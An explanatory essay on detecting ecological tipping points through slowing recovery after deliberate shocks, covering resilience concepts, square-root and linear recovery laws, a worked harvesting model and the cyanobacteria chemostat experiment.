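# Measuring recovery after deliberate shocks to detect an approaching tipping point

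## Tipping points and two ways to detect a loss of stability

In ecology, a tipping point is the level of stress at which a system's current stable state disappears and the system shifts to another. Stress here means a slowly changing outside condition, such as the harvest from a fish stock or the flow of nutrients into a lake. The shift can be fast and hard to undo, so managers of fisheries, lakes and grazing land want to know how close these systems are to one. Average population size is a poor guide to this, even though it is the obvious quantity to monitor.

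According to Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the Lake Michigan fishery caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940, with some ups and downs. Catches rose noticeably over the next four years, but by the 1950s the trout were close to extinction because natural reproduction had failed completely. Holling follows an earlier study in naming the trigger as the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Lampreys were still very scarce when the trout collapsed. But the fishery was probably already taking as much as the stock could sustain, and heavy fishing tends to leave a stock of younger fish, so a small extra loss was enough to cause the collapse. In Holling's interpretation, decades of harvesting had reduced the stock's ability to absorb a surprise, and a change in the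 climate or a new competitor would have had the same effect if the lamprey had not arrived.

Catch is only a rough measure of abundance, and Holling concedes that catch statistics exaggerate how sudden such declines are. Still, the figures would have given a manager in the early 1940s no reason for alarm. Dakos (2011) makes the general point in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a doctoral thesis on warning signals, that the state of a system may change very little before it reaches a tipping point, and that models of complex systems are usually too inaccurate to predict where the tipping point lies.

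### Stable states, valleys and a shallow lake

A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance, as a ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a small push up the slope. The valley is the state's basin of attraction, which includes every position from which the ball rolls to the bottom, and the surrounding hilltops mark its edge. Some systems have alternative stable states, like a landscape with two valleys. Such a system can persist in either state under the same outside conditions, and its history determines which one it occupies.

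As stress rises, the valley grows shallower and narrower, and the hilltop on one side moves closer to the valley floor. The ball stays at the bottom, which may hardly move, so the average state gives little warning. At the tipping point, the valley flattens out and the ball rolls into the neighbouring one. But when the valley is small, a push that would previously have been harmless can carry the ball over the hilltop before the stress reaches the tipping point.

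Dakos describes shallow lakes as perhaps the best-documented real case. Under the same conditions, a shallow lake may be clear, with plants growing under the water, or turbid, and each state maintains itself. In the clear lake, the plants hold the sediment in place, alter the cycling of nutrients and affect which animals eat which. This keeps the water clear, which favours more plants. In the turbid lake, few plants hold the sediment down, so it mixes back into the water and keeps new plants from settling, while the available nutrients feed blooms of algae.

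Suppose farms and towns add more nutrients to the lake every year. For a long time the plants keep the water clear, even at nutrient levels that would make a lake without plants turbid. Above some level they can no longer do so, and the water becomes turbid. Reducing nutrients to just below that level does not clear the water, because the feedbacks of the turbid state now keep it turbid. The water clears only when nutrients fall to a second, lower threshold. This gap between the stress level at which a system collapses and the level at which it recovers is called hysteresis.

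Grazing land can behave similarly. Holling cites a 17-year experiment on arid range in the western United States, in which the researcher varied the intensity of grazing. Once shrubs and trees had grown large and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back unless the shrubs were removed too.

Many systems have no tipping point in this sense. Dakos gives the example of an elastic band, which lengthens smoothly under a growing pull and shortens again when the pull eases. Other systems change sharply around a threshold but return by the same route once conditions improve. A steep decline in a record is therefore weak evidence of alternative stable states. Showing that such states exist requires evidence like that from the grazing experiment, where the old state did not return after the stress ended.

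### The speed of return and the largest shock a system survives

Ecologists have used the word "resilience" for two different quantities. Engineering resilience describes behaviour close to the stable state and is usually measured by how fast the system returns after a small shock. Ecological resilience is the size of the largest shock that the system can absorb without shifting to another state. In the valley picture, engineering resilience depends on how steep the ground is near the bottom, and ecological resilience depends on how far away the hilltop is. Holling distinguished the two in 1973, calling the first "stability" and the second "resilience". His essay *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) introduced the names that most of the literature now uses.

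Anyone worried about a collapse wants to know the second quantity, but it is very hard to measure. The direct test is to hit the system with larger and larger shocks until it fails to recover, which would destroy the fishery. The alternative is to work out the shape of the whole landscape, but Holling doubted in 1973 that anyone would often know enough about an ecosystem to do so. The speed of return is much easier to measure, because a small push near the bottom of the valley is enough and carries little risk of sending the ball over the top.

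So researchers use the speed of return as a stand-in for the largest survivable shock, which is valid as long as the two decline together. They should do so near the kind of tipping point described above, because the valley floor and the hilltop move closer together until they meet. The ground is level at both places, so the slope between them flattens as they approach each other. The ball then has less far to go before it escapes, and it rolls back more slowly when it doesn't. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, compared the recovery rate (how fast a system returns after a small shock) with the size of the basin of attraction in four simple models: a grazed population, a lake that recycles nutrients, plants in a shallow lake, and a pair of interacting species. Dakos says that in more realistic models the two still rise and fall together,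 and that the relation is often close to a straight line.

Some experimental evidence also supports using slow recovery as a stand-in for vulnerability. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* reports that laboratory populations of budding yeast recovered more slowly and became more vulnerable to disturbance as the experimenters brought them closer to the tipping point for collapse. However, this evidence comes from a single species in a laboratory, where the experimenters could map out the stable states beforehand.

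Holling argues that ecological resilience can fall while engineering resilience is high, and the semi-arid grasslands of eastern and southern Africa are one of his examples. Wild herds used to graze there in intense bursts with periods of rest between them, which maintained a mix of productive grasses and deep-rooted, drought-resistant ones. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses spread and output rose in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses dwindled, so the next serious drought could let woody shrubs take over. A rancher who clipped a patch of grass and timed its regrowth would presumably have seen a quick recovery, because the productive grasses were thriving, but would have learned little about how the land would respond to drought. An ecosystem can be displaced in many directions, and a small shock in one direction may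 not reveal that the tipping point is getting closer in another.

Comparing recovery rates between different systems is also unreliable. The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests, is very rare for long stretches, then breaks out and destroys the mature fir trees. Yet the budworm, its enemies and the forest have persisted together through six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Holling calls this community highly unstable and enormously resilient. A recovery rate is best compared with earlier values from the same system, as the stress on it rises.

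Even a correctly forecast shift may not matter much. *The effect of climate change on the resilience of ecosystems* argues that in ecosystems where vegetation grows in spatial patterns, both kinds of resilience can signal shifts from one arrangement of plants to another that have little effect on the ecosystem's overall productivity.

### Applying a shock, or watching the fluctuations

The first method is to measure recovery directly. An experimenter applies a shock, a deliberate and brief change to the system's state such as the removal of a tenth of its biomass, and times the system's return. Repeating this at increasing levels of stress shows whether recovery is slowing. Because the experimenter knows when the shock came and how large it was, there is little doubt about what the system is recovering from. The shocks can be very small, and simulations suggest that they can also be local.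 In simulated populations scattered over many patches of habitat, recovery from a disturbance in one place takes longer as the whole network nears extinction. Dakos compared a range of warning signals in three models of desertification and found that only a lengthening recovery time was dependable in all three. However, repeated, systematic shocks are not feasible for most natural systems, and some, such as ocean currents, are too large to disturb on purpose.

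Observers also need to time the recovery, because seeing a system recover can mislead them about its stability. Dakos recalls that Caribbean coral reefs, already stressed by overfishing and nutrients, seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981, as they had from countless earlier hurricanes. Observers took this to mean that the reefs were robust. Within a few years, a disease had killed nearly all the sea urchins that grazed on algae, the algae spread, and the corals crashed. With this method, observers would have checked whether the reefs were recovering more slowly than after earlier storms.

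The second method relies on disturbances that the system undergoes anyway, such as weather, disease, and chance births and deaths in a population. If the population recovers slowly, the effect of each disturbance lingers, so successive measurements resemble one another more closely and the effects accumulate into wider swings. A researcher with a long series of measurements can detect these changes with statistics, chiefly autocorrelation for the resemblance and variance for the swings, and infer that recovery is slowing. These statistics, called passive indicators, need no intervention and work on old records. Dakos, for example, found rising autocorrelation before eight large climate shifts in the Earth's past. But the researcher has to make assumptions about disturbances that nobody measured, and depends on the quality of the record. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based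 resilience indicators*, a recent paper, describes one of the resulting problems.

Both methods are used to track the rate at which small deviations die away, so they share that rate's limitation as a warning sign. Van Nes and Scheffer caution that a falling recovery rate does not necessarily mean that a switch to an alternative state is near, and Kefi (2013) likewise concludes that indicators specific to catastrophic shifts are still lacking.

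### Where the idea came from

The underlying effect is called critical slowing down, a term from physics, where a material takes longer to settle after a disturbance the closer it is to a phase transition. The textbook example is a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Holling's 1973 review gave ecologists the vocabulary of basins and boundaries, but it did not use slow recovery as a warning. It treated speed of return as separate from resilience, and sometimes opposed to it.

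In 1984, C. Wissel proved that in a broad class of mathematical models the recovery rate falls to zero at a tipping point. He also proposed measuring return times at several stress levels and extrapolating to find the tipping point, and suggested harvesting experiments as a test. Preliminary trials on rotifers, microscopic aquatic animals, agreed well with the theory. The direct method is therefore as old as the proposal to use slowing recovery as a warning in ecology.

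More than twenty years later, van Nes and Scheffer examined the effect in six ecological models and argued that slow recovery could serve as a generic indicator. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and nine co-authors, including Dakos, published a review in *Nature* that described both the direct and passive methods and collected possible examples from climate records, lakes, epileptic seizures and financial markets. Much of the evidence at that point came from simulations and historical records. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues then tested the direct method in the laboratory on cyanobacteria under rising light stress, in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012).

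## Why recovery slows before a tipping point

The cyanobacteria experiment tested a prediction that follows from school calculus. Take a system that a single number x can describe, such as the biomass of a population, and suppose that its rate of change depends only on its present size:

dx/dt = f(x)

At a stable state s, gains and losses balance, so f(s) = 0. Slightly above s, losses exceed gains and f is negative, while slightly below s, gains exceed losses and f is positive. The graph of f therefore slopes downwards at s.

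In the valley picture, f gives the ball's speed and direction. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, warns against taking the ball too literally. A real ball picks up momentum and rolls through flat stretches, but this one's speed is proportional to the slope under it, so it moves more and more slowly as it nears the bottom.

### Exponential return and the recovery rate

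Now apply a small shock that leaves the system at s + y, where y is the deviation from the stable state. Over a short enough stretch any smooth graph is nearly a straight line, so f(s + y) is close to f(s) + f′(s)y. The first term is zero, which leaves

dy/dt ≈ −λy, with λ = −f′(s)

The constant λ is the recovery rate. It measures how steeply the growth curve crosses zero at the stable state, and the minus sign makes it a positive number. The solution of this equation is exponential decay:

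y(t) = y₀e^(−λt)

where y₀ is the deviation just after the shock. Taking logarithms of the size of the deviation gives ln|y| = ln|y₀| − λt. A plot of log deviation against time is therefore a straight line that falls by λ per unit of time. A bigger shock raises the starting point of the line but leaves its slope alone, as long as the shock is small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.

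After the relaxation time, 1/λ, the deviation has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. Its half-life is 0.69/λ. Many papers, including *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024), keep the minus sign, so the recovery rate is a negative number that rises towards zero as the tipping point approaches, but the meaning is the same.

Most real systems need more than one number to describe them. For these systems, the same approximation gives several rates, one for each independent direction in which the system can deviate. The fast components decay first and the slowest dominates the rest of the recovery, so λ stands for the slowest rate. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, caution that reducing the system to one dimension can fail when several rates are similar.

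At a tipping point, λ reaches zero because a stable state and an unstable state meet. The growth curve slopes downwards at a stable state and upwards at an unstable one, so its slope must be zero where they meet, and a small deviation there neither shrinks nor grows at an exponential rate. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, add that if λ is positive some way from the tipping point and the system changes smoothly with stress, λ must pass through the values in between before reaching zero. This guarantees a decline, but not one that starts early enough to be useful. The timing depends on the kind of tipping point.

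### The square-root law at a fold

At a fold bifurcation, a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish. Before that point, the growth curve forms a hump above zero between the two states, crossing zero at the unstable state on the left and the stable state on the right. Rising stress lowers the hump and brings the two states closer together. At the tipping point, the top of the hump just touches zero. With any more stress, losses exceed gains everywhere nearby, so the system shifts to another state.

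Close to its top, any ordinary smooth hump looks like a parabola. If x is the distance from the top, then in suitable units

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here μ is the height of the hump. Near the tipping point the height shrinks in proportion to the stress still to come, so μ serves as the distance to the tipping point. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a stable state at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. The derivative of μ − x² is −2x, which equals −2√μ at the stable state. Hence

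λ = 2√μ

Suppose that μ falls from 1 to 0.25, which is three quarters of the way to the tipping point. The recovery rate falls only by half, from 2 to 1. It loses the other half over the last quarter of the distance, so much of the warning comes late. Someone who takes a halved recovery rate to mean that the system is halfway to the tipping point will badly underestimate how close it is.

The recovery rate λ falls along a curve, but since λ² = 4μ, its square falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. In a real system, an unknown constant replaces the 4, so a single measurement of λ cannot locate the tipping point. Measurements at two or more levels of stress can in principle locate it, by fitting a line to the values of λ² and extending it to zero.

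The method works very well on clean simulations. *Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024) used an equivalent method, fitting a straight line to the inverse square of the recovery time in a population model. The line reached zero at a parameter value of 85.6, and the exact tipping point was at 85.5. In *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022), a simulation of shifting friendly and hostile relations, the recovery rate varied as the distance to the fold raised to the power 0.51, close to the theoretical 0.5. With field measurements, scatter in the estimates of λ would make any extrapolated line far less certain.

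The fold equation also shows why λ can be used as a measure of the largest survivable shock. The stable state lies at √μ and the edge of its basin at −√μ, so the distance between them is 2√μ, which is also the expression for λ. Wagener (2013), in *Regime shifts*, finds the same relation for systems that change in discrete steps, where the two quantities are approximately equal and the approximation improves closer to the fold. He notes that mechanical engineers have long known an equivalent effect in a loaded strut. When tapped, the strut goes "ting" if it is unloaded and "bong" if it is under moderate load, and it gives a long, low wobble if it is about to buckle.

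### Transcritical points, where the decline is steady

At a transcritical bifurcation the stable and unstable states also meet, but they cross and exchange stability instead of vanishing. Ecological models often contain such points because a species that is absent stays absent, which makes zero a resting state at every level of stress. The simplest example is

dx/dt = μx − x²

The resting states are 0 and μ. The derivative is μ − 2x, which equals −μ at the stable state x = μ, so the recovery rate λ is μ. This time the recovery rate itself falls linearly, so it has halved when μ is halfway to the tipping point.

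In this example the population shrinks smoothly to zero as μ falls to zero, but other transcritical points do produce a sudden jump. Suppose one species occupies a site, and a rival can take over only if enough of its individuals arrive together. As conditions change, the number required falls to zero, and after that a few arrivals are enough to start a takeover.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, work through an equation that makes the two kinds of tipping point easy to compare:

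dx/dt = k(x − a)(x − b), with b greater than a and k positive

The stable state is a, the unstable state is b, and the recovery rate is k(b − a), which is proportional to the gap between them. The fold equation also has this form once the sign of x is reversed. As stress rises, the gap closes at a steady pace toward a transcritical point, whereas toward a fold it closes slowly at first and much faster near the end.

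| Share of the distance to the tipping point already covered | Recovery rate left at a fold | Recovery rate left at a transcritical point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 87% | 75% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 32% | 10% |
| 99% | 10% | 1% |

These laws hold beyond the two toy equations. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) derives a "recovery exponent", the power of the distance to which λ is proportional. The exponent is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for a transcritical point, a Hopf bifurcation (where a steady state gives way to oscillation) and a pitchfork (where one state splits into two). In numerical work on a transcritical point, *Scaling invariance* (2026) found that the relaxation time grew as the distance to the power −1, which matches the linear law.

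### A harvested population in numbers

To see the square-root law in days and grams, take the harvesting model that van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator*, adapted for their work on shocks confined to one part of a landscape. Earlier researchers had used it to study overexploitation and the collapse of overgrazed dry land. For a single well-mixed population it reads

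dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − cN²/(N² + H²)

N is the biomass in grams per square metre. The first term describes growth, with a maximum rate r of 1 per day and a ceiling K of 10 grams per square metre. The second term describes the harvest, which is small when biomass is scarce, reaches half its maximum when biomass is H = 1 gram per square metre, and levels off at c. This maximum harvest rate, c, is the stress on the population.

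The population can collapse because the harvest levels off at high biomass. When biomass drops from 7 to 5 grams per square metre, the harvest falls only from 98% to 96% of its maximum, so harvesting removes almost as much from the smaller population.

At c = 2.0, growth and harvest balance at three values of N, namely 0.68, 2.00 and 7.32. The highest is the healthy state and the lowest is the overexploited one. The middle value is unstable and marks the boundary between them, so a population that falls below 2.00 carries on down to 0.68. To find the recovery rate of the healthy state, differentiate the right-hand side with the values of r, K and H filled in:

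f′(N) = 1 − N/5 − 2cN/(N² + 1)²

At N = 7.32 this comes to 1 − 1.463 − 0.010 = −0.473, so λ is about 0.47 per day. At c = 2.55 the healthy state has moved to 5.55, and the same formula gives 1 − 1.110 − 0.028 = −0.138, so λ is about 0.14 per day. Repeating the calculation at other harvest rates gives these values:

| Harvest rate c | Healthy biomass | Edge of the basin | Gap | λ per day | Half-life in days |
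|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 5.32 | 0.473 | 1.5 |
| 2.30 | 6.59 | 2.89 | 3.70 | 0.333 | 2.1 |
| 2.50 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 2.15 | 0.192 | 3.6 |
| 2.55 | 5.55 | 4.00 | 1.55 | 0.138 | 5.0 |
| 2.60 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 0.038 | 18.0 |

The fold lies at a harvest rate of c ≈ 2.604. When the harvest rate rises by 28%, from 2.0 to 2.55, healthy biomass falls roughly in proportion, by 24%, but the half-life of a deviation more than triples. In simulations by van de Leemput and colleagues, recovery from the removal of 10% of the biomass also took longer at the higher of these two rates.

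The square-root law fits the model closely, even though its derivation assumes that the system is near the fold. Going from 2.0 to 2.55 covers 91% of the distance to the tipping point. At 2.55, the law predicts that 30% of the original recovery rate remains, and the model gives 29%.

Suppose a manager has measured λ only at harvest rates of 2.0 and 2.3 and wants to estimate how much further the harvest can rise. A straight line through the two values of λ² reaches zero at 2.59, just short of the true tipping point. A straight line through the two values of λ reaches zero at 3.01, and a manager who trusted that figure would drive the population to collapse while still expecting to be well below the limit. The opposite mistake, extrapolating λ² at a transcritical point, is safer because it predicts the shift too early. An observer who makes this mistake with measurements at the start and halfway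 to the tipping point will expect the shift with a third of the original distance still to go. Anyone who does not know which kind of tipping point lies ahead would do better to plan around the earlier of the two estimates.

The gap between the healthy state and the edge of its basin shrinks almost exactly in proportion to λ. Dividing λ by the gap gives roughly 0.09 in every row of the table. In this model, recovery from a small shock therefore indicates how large a shock the population could survive.

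The last row also shows that a small increase in c can make a harmless test dangerous. Removing 10% of the biomass at c = 2.55 leaves 4.99 grams per square metre, which is above the edge at 4.00. At c = 2.60 the same removal leaves 4.50, which is below the edge at 4.56, and the population collapses. Even at c = 2.55, a 10% shock is not small enough for the derivation. The growth curve bends noticeably over that distance, so the population starts recovering at less than two thirds of the speed predicted from λ alone.

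These figures assume that the harvest rate stays fixed while the population recovers. Wagener points out that this assumption must fail if stress keeps rising, because the relaxation time grows without limit near the fold and the system eventually cannot keep up. If c rose by 0.01 a day, it would go from 2.55 to the tipping point in five or six days, which is about how long a deviation takes to halve at 2.55. The population could still be close to its old healthy level after the healthy state had disappeared. Repeated recovery measurements are useful only if stress rises slowly compared with recovery.

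### Van Nes and Scheffer's six models

In 2007 van Nes and Scheffer used a range of ecological models to ask whether slowing would be visible early enough to be useful. Three of the four simple models have a fold: the grazed population (very similar to the harvested one above), the nutrient-recycling lake and the shallow-lake plants. The fourth, a classic Lotka–Volterra model of interacting species, has a transcritical point, as do two models that are more complex.

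They measured recovery much as an experimenter would, by disturbing the model slightly and fitting an exponential curve to its return. To compare recovery with basin size, they calculated λ from the linearised equations and measured the basin as the distance from the stable state to the unstable one.

Recovery typically began to slow far from the tipping point, and its rate then declined smoothly to zero. The basin of attraction shrank along with the recovery rate, as in the harvesting model.

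Under the square-root law, λ falls even far from the tipping point, but gently at first. An observer who can detect only drops in λ of at least 30% would notice an approaching fold after the system had covered about half the distance to it, and an approaching transcritical point after 30% of the distance. A simulation without noise therefore cannot show whether slow recovery gives an early warning in practice, because that depends heavily on how precisely someone can measure it.

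λ and basin size do not always match closely either. In Wagener's example, a steady state loses stability through growing oscillations (a subcritical Hopf bifurcation). There λ shrinks in proportion to the distance to the tipping point, but the basin shrinks only as the square root of that distance. When λ has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the largest shock the system can survive has only halved, so judging the danger by the recovery rate would overstate it.

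Meyer argues that the speed of recovery also matters in its own right when shocks are repeated. A system that has mostly recovered before the next shock is much harder to push out of its basin than one that has barely begun to recover. But the pull back towards the stable state may be strongest partway up the side of the basin, farther than small shocks push the system. A system whose basin has a flat bottom and steep sides would recover slowly in every small test and still withstand a long series of shocks.

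## The cyanobacteria experiment under rising light

Cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, are photosynthetic bacteria that can dominate lakes and seas, and some are toxic. They suit a test of critical slowing down because an experimenter can raise the stress on them by turning up a lamp, remove some by diluting the culture, and track their density by measuring how much light passes through the vessel. Strong light can also give a population two alternative stable states, one dense and one collapsed, so the population has a tipping point to approach.

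### How a dense population protects itself

Cyanobacteria grow faster with more light up to a certain intensity. Beyond it, photosynthesis slows down, an effect called photoinhibition. According to *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* (van der Bolt and van Nes, 2021), strong light damages the photosynthetic machinery, and the mechanisms that protect cells from this damage can also reduce photosynthesis. *Network resilience* (2020) explains that cells shade one another when they cannot escape the light. The cells nearest the lamp absorb and scatter light, so less reaches the cells behind them.

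Turning up the lamp on a dense population lets harmful light reach further into the vessel, and average growth falls. If growth falls far enough, the population thins and casts less shade. This exposes more cells to harmful light, and growth falls again. Above a critical light level, this cycle continues until the population collapses.

Somewhat below that level, the outcome depends on the starting number of cells. A dense population shades itself and survives, while a sparse one dies out at the same light intensity.

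### The chemostat model

Van der Bolt and van Nes describe this feedback with a model of a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows at a steady rate while the same volume of culture flows out and carries cells with it. If A is the biomass in grams per cubic metre, then

dA/dt = pA − lA

Here l is the rate at which the outflow removes cells, and p is the production rate averaged over the whole vessel. Production varies from place to place because the light does. The lamp shines from the side, and the light fades with distance z from the lit wall according to the Lambert–Beer law:

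I(z) = I₀e^(−kAz)

I₀ is the incoming light and k measures how strongly each gram of biomass dims it. (The full model also includes dimming by the water itself, which is small enough to ignore here.) The production rate at light level I is

P(I) = Pmax × I/(aI² + bI + c)

with a = Ik/Iopt², b = 1 − 2Ik/Iopt and c = Ik. In dim light the bottom of this fraction is nearly constant, so production rises in proportion to light. In very strong light the squared term takes over and production falls. The peak, Pmax, comes at the optimum light level Iopt. The constant Ik sets how steeply production rises in dim light. Averaging P over the width of the vessel gives p.

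Van der Bolt and van Nes chose values that describe phytoplankton in a real chemostat:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the vessel along the light path | D | 0.05 m |
| Maximum production rate | Pmax | 0.49 per day |
| Loss rate | l | 0.4 per day |
| Optimum light | Iopt | 150 |
| Constant for the initial slope | Ik | 40 |
| Dimming by biomass | k | 3 m² per gram |
| Dimming by the water | kd | 0.00001 per metre |

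Light levels, here and below, are in micromoles of photons per square metre per second.

At an incoming light of 800, more than five times the optimum, growth and loss balance at a biomass of 21.8 grams per cubic metre. Cells at the lit wall produce at only 0.25 per day because of photoinhibition, and cells at the far wall produce at 0.27 because only 31 units of light reach them. Both rates are below the loss rate of 0.4. The cells in the middle, where the light is close to 150, produce at nearly 0.49 and sustain the population. If the experimenter removed almost all the biomass, every remaining cell would be in full light, producing at 0.25 and washing out at 0.4, and the population would disappear.

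### The recovery rate the model predicts

The recovery rate in this model has a simple form. Changing the variable of integration from distance to accumulated shade, s = kAz, turns the total growth term pA into

(1/kD) × ∫ P(I₀e^(−s)) ds, taken from s = 0 to s = kAD

Biomass now appears only in the upper limit of the integral. Differentiating with respect to A therefore leaves only the production rate at that limit, which is the production rate at the far wall. With I₁ for the light that leaves the vessel there, the recovery rate is

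λ = l − P(I₁)

Adding a little biomass has the same effect as adding all the new cells at the far wall of the vessel, where the light is dimmest. They add production at the rate P(I₁) and losses at the rate l, so the surplus decays at the rate l − P(I₁). The tipping point comes when the light at the far wall is strong enough for production there to match losses, at I₁ = 62.

Solving the equations at several light levels gives the following values.

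| Incoming light | Biomass | Edge of the basin | Light leaving | λ per day | Half-life in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | none | 40 | 0.083 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 13.9 | none | 25 | 0.168 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 19.5 | 1.2 | 22 | 0.192 | 3.6 |
| 600 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 24 | 0.172 | 4.0 |
| 800 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 31 | 0.132 | 5.3 |
| 900 | 21.5 | 13.8 | 36 | 0.102 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 45 | 0.057 | 12.1 |

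The fold lies at an incoming light of 1,047, and biomass gives almost no warning of it. A population at 1,000 is slightly denser than one at 400, although its recovery rate is 70% lower and it could survive losing only a fifth of its biomass.

As the light rises from 100, recovery first speeds up, because the population was short of light. Recovery is fastest at 365 and slows from there to 1,047. Above 365, a few cells can also no longer colonise an empty vessel, so the collapsed state becomes stable. An experimenter who raised the light from 100 to 400 and saw recovery speed up would be right that the population had become more stable, but it would have moved away from the danger of too little light, not too much.

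These numbers come from the model. The real experiment may have had a different tipping point or different recovery times, but it should show the same pattern above the light level at which recovery is fastest.

### What Veraart and colleagues did and found

Veraart and colleagues studied a cyanobacterial population in a microcosm, a small laboratory ecosystem, where photoinhibition drives the population to a tipping point once the light passes a critical level. As the light rose, they gave the population small shocks and measured its recovery. Over a large range of conditions, recovery slowed as the population approached the critical point. The autocorrelation of small fluctuations in the population's state also rose towards the tipping point. To their knowledge, their report was the first evidence that recovery slows in this way in a living system.

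*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a record that fits this experiment: cyanobacteria in chemostats under gradually increasing light, with dilutions as the shocks. The record contains 7,784 observations over 28.86 days, or about one every five minutes. Dilutions divide it into six stretches, so they are about five days apart on average.

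Nobody had to count cells. A sensor recorded the light leaving the vessel, and the Lambert–Beer law converts that reading into density. Rearranged for biomass, the law reads

A = ln(I₀/I₁)/(kD)

The measurement is very sensitive in a dense culture. In the model at an incoming light of 800, removing 10% of the biomass raises the outgoing light from 31 to 42, an increase of nearly 40%. A sensor can therefore closely track the recovery from a small dilution without taking samples that would disturb the population further. But converting outgoing light to biomass density assumes that a gram of biomass always dims the light by the same amount. If cells changed their pigment as the lamp grew brighter, the inferred density would drift even if the true density stayed the same.

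The abstract of the 2012 paper describes its results only in words. It does not give the species, the number of vessels, the light steps, the size of the dilutions or the way the recovery curves were fitted. It also has no figures for recovery rates, autocorrelation or the light level at which each population collapsed. The abstract supports the claim that recovery slowed as the tipping point approached, but it does not show how large the slowing was or how far from the tipping point it became detectable. The method's usefulness to a lake manager depends on both.

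### The claim about ranking and the disclaimer about timing

Veraart and colleagues suggested that indicators of slowing down could help rank complex systems on a broad scale from resilient to fragile. They also wrote that random variation makes it impossible to predict when a critical transition will happen.

The chemostat model shows why the disclaimer is reasonable. At an incoming light of 1,000, near the tipping point, the edge of the basin is only a fifth below the normal biomass, so a run of chance losses could push the population over it while the healthy state still exists.

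The collapse can also come long after the light passes the tipping point. Suppose the experimenter raises the light from 1,000 to 1,100, about 5% past the tipping point. The healthy state no longer exists, but production still almost balances losses when biomass is near its old level. In the model, the population loses only about a tenth of its biomass in the first month and takes about ten weeks to halve. An observer who dated the tipping point by the visible collapse would date it far too late and, if the light had kept rising, would also overestimate the light level at which it occurred.

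Extrapolation is little help until the tipping point is close. A straight line through two values of λ² nearly located the tipping point in the harvesting model, but it is less accurate here. The line through measurements at light levels of 400 and 600 gives a tipping point of about 1,410, a third too high, because recovery has barely begun to slow at those levels. The line through measurements at 800 and 900 gives 1,050, almost exactly right. These estimates include no measurement error. With real scatter, the early estimate would be even worse, and an experimenter would not know which of the two to believe.

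Recovery rates are a poor way to rank the fragility of different systems, as the spruce budworm example showed. The cyanobacteria experiment compared a population with itself, but even then, slower recovery reliably indicates greater fragility only above the light level at which recovery is fastest. In the model, the population recovers more slowly at a light level of 100 than at 900, so ranking by recovery rate would make it seem more fragile at 100. But at 100 it has no collapsed state to fall into, and it would regrow from even a handful of surviving cells.

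### Two methods on one population

Few data sets allow a direct comparison of recovery from shocks with passive indicators. Veraart and colleagues measured both in the same kind of culture under the same rising light, and both changed in the direction that theory predicts. They therefore took the rise in autocorrelation as support for using it as an indirect indicator of slowing.

The reanalysis by Nathaniel and colleagues adds a second passive indicator. They treated the dilutions as outside interference and kept only the last 250 observations before each new dilution, about a day's worth, which left 1,500 of the 7,784 points. Their indicator measures how badly a small set of patterns, each growing or decaying at a steady rate, predicts the next observation. This error should grow near a tipping point, because slowly fading patterns accumulate and random disturbances linger, and it did grow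 in the cyanobacteria record.

This is weaker confirmation than a second experiment would be, because autocorrelation and the new indicator both depend on how long disturbances linger. Nathaniel and colleagues also tested how well their indicator distinguishes systems that tip from systems that don't, but they did this in simulations, where they could run both kinds many times. An experiment that drives a culture to collapse cannot show how often an indicator would raise a false alarm in a culture that was never in danger.

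Passive measurements between shocks are also difficult because the population may still be recovering when the supposedly undisturbed stretch begins. In the model, about 60% of the original deviation remains four days after a dilution at an incoming light of 800, and about 80% remains at 1,000. This leftover recovery adds a slow drift to the data, which raises autocorrelation whether or not the system is near a tipping point. Slower recovery increases the drift if the shocks are far apart compared with the relaxation time, but reduces it if they are close together. Researchers can subtract a trend before they calculate autocorrelation, but the result then depends partly on how they subtract it.

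The direct method avoids most of this but yields few measurements. A month of readings taken every five minutes gives thousands of data points for the passive method but only about five recoveries for the direct one.

### Replication, rising light and repeated dilutions

Five recoveries from one vessel can be enough to establish a trend. If each were slower than the last, chance alone would produce that order only once in 120 tries. The трend would not identify the cause, however, because light, the age of the culture and the number of previous shocks all increased during the experiment, and any of these might slow recovery. A second vessel under constant light, diluted on the same schedule, would separate the effect of light from the other two.

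The experiment used more than one chemostat, and Veraart (2022), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to tipping point*, archived the data for anyone to reuse non-commercially. Extra vessels guard against an accident in one of them, such as contamination or a failing pump. But if they all followed the same rising light schedule, the effects of light still can't be separated from the effects of time.

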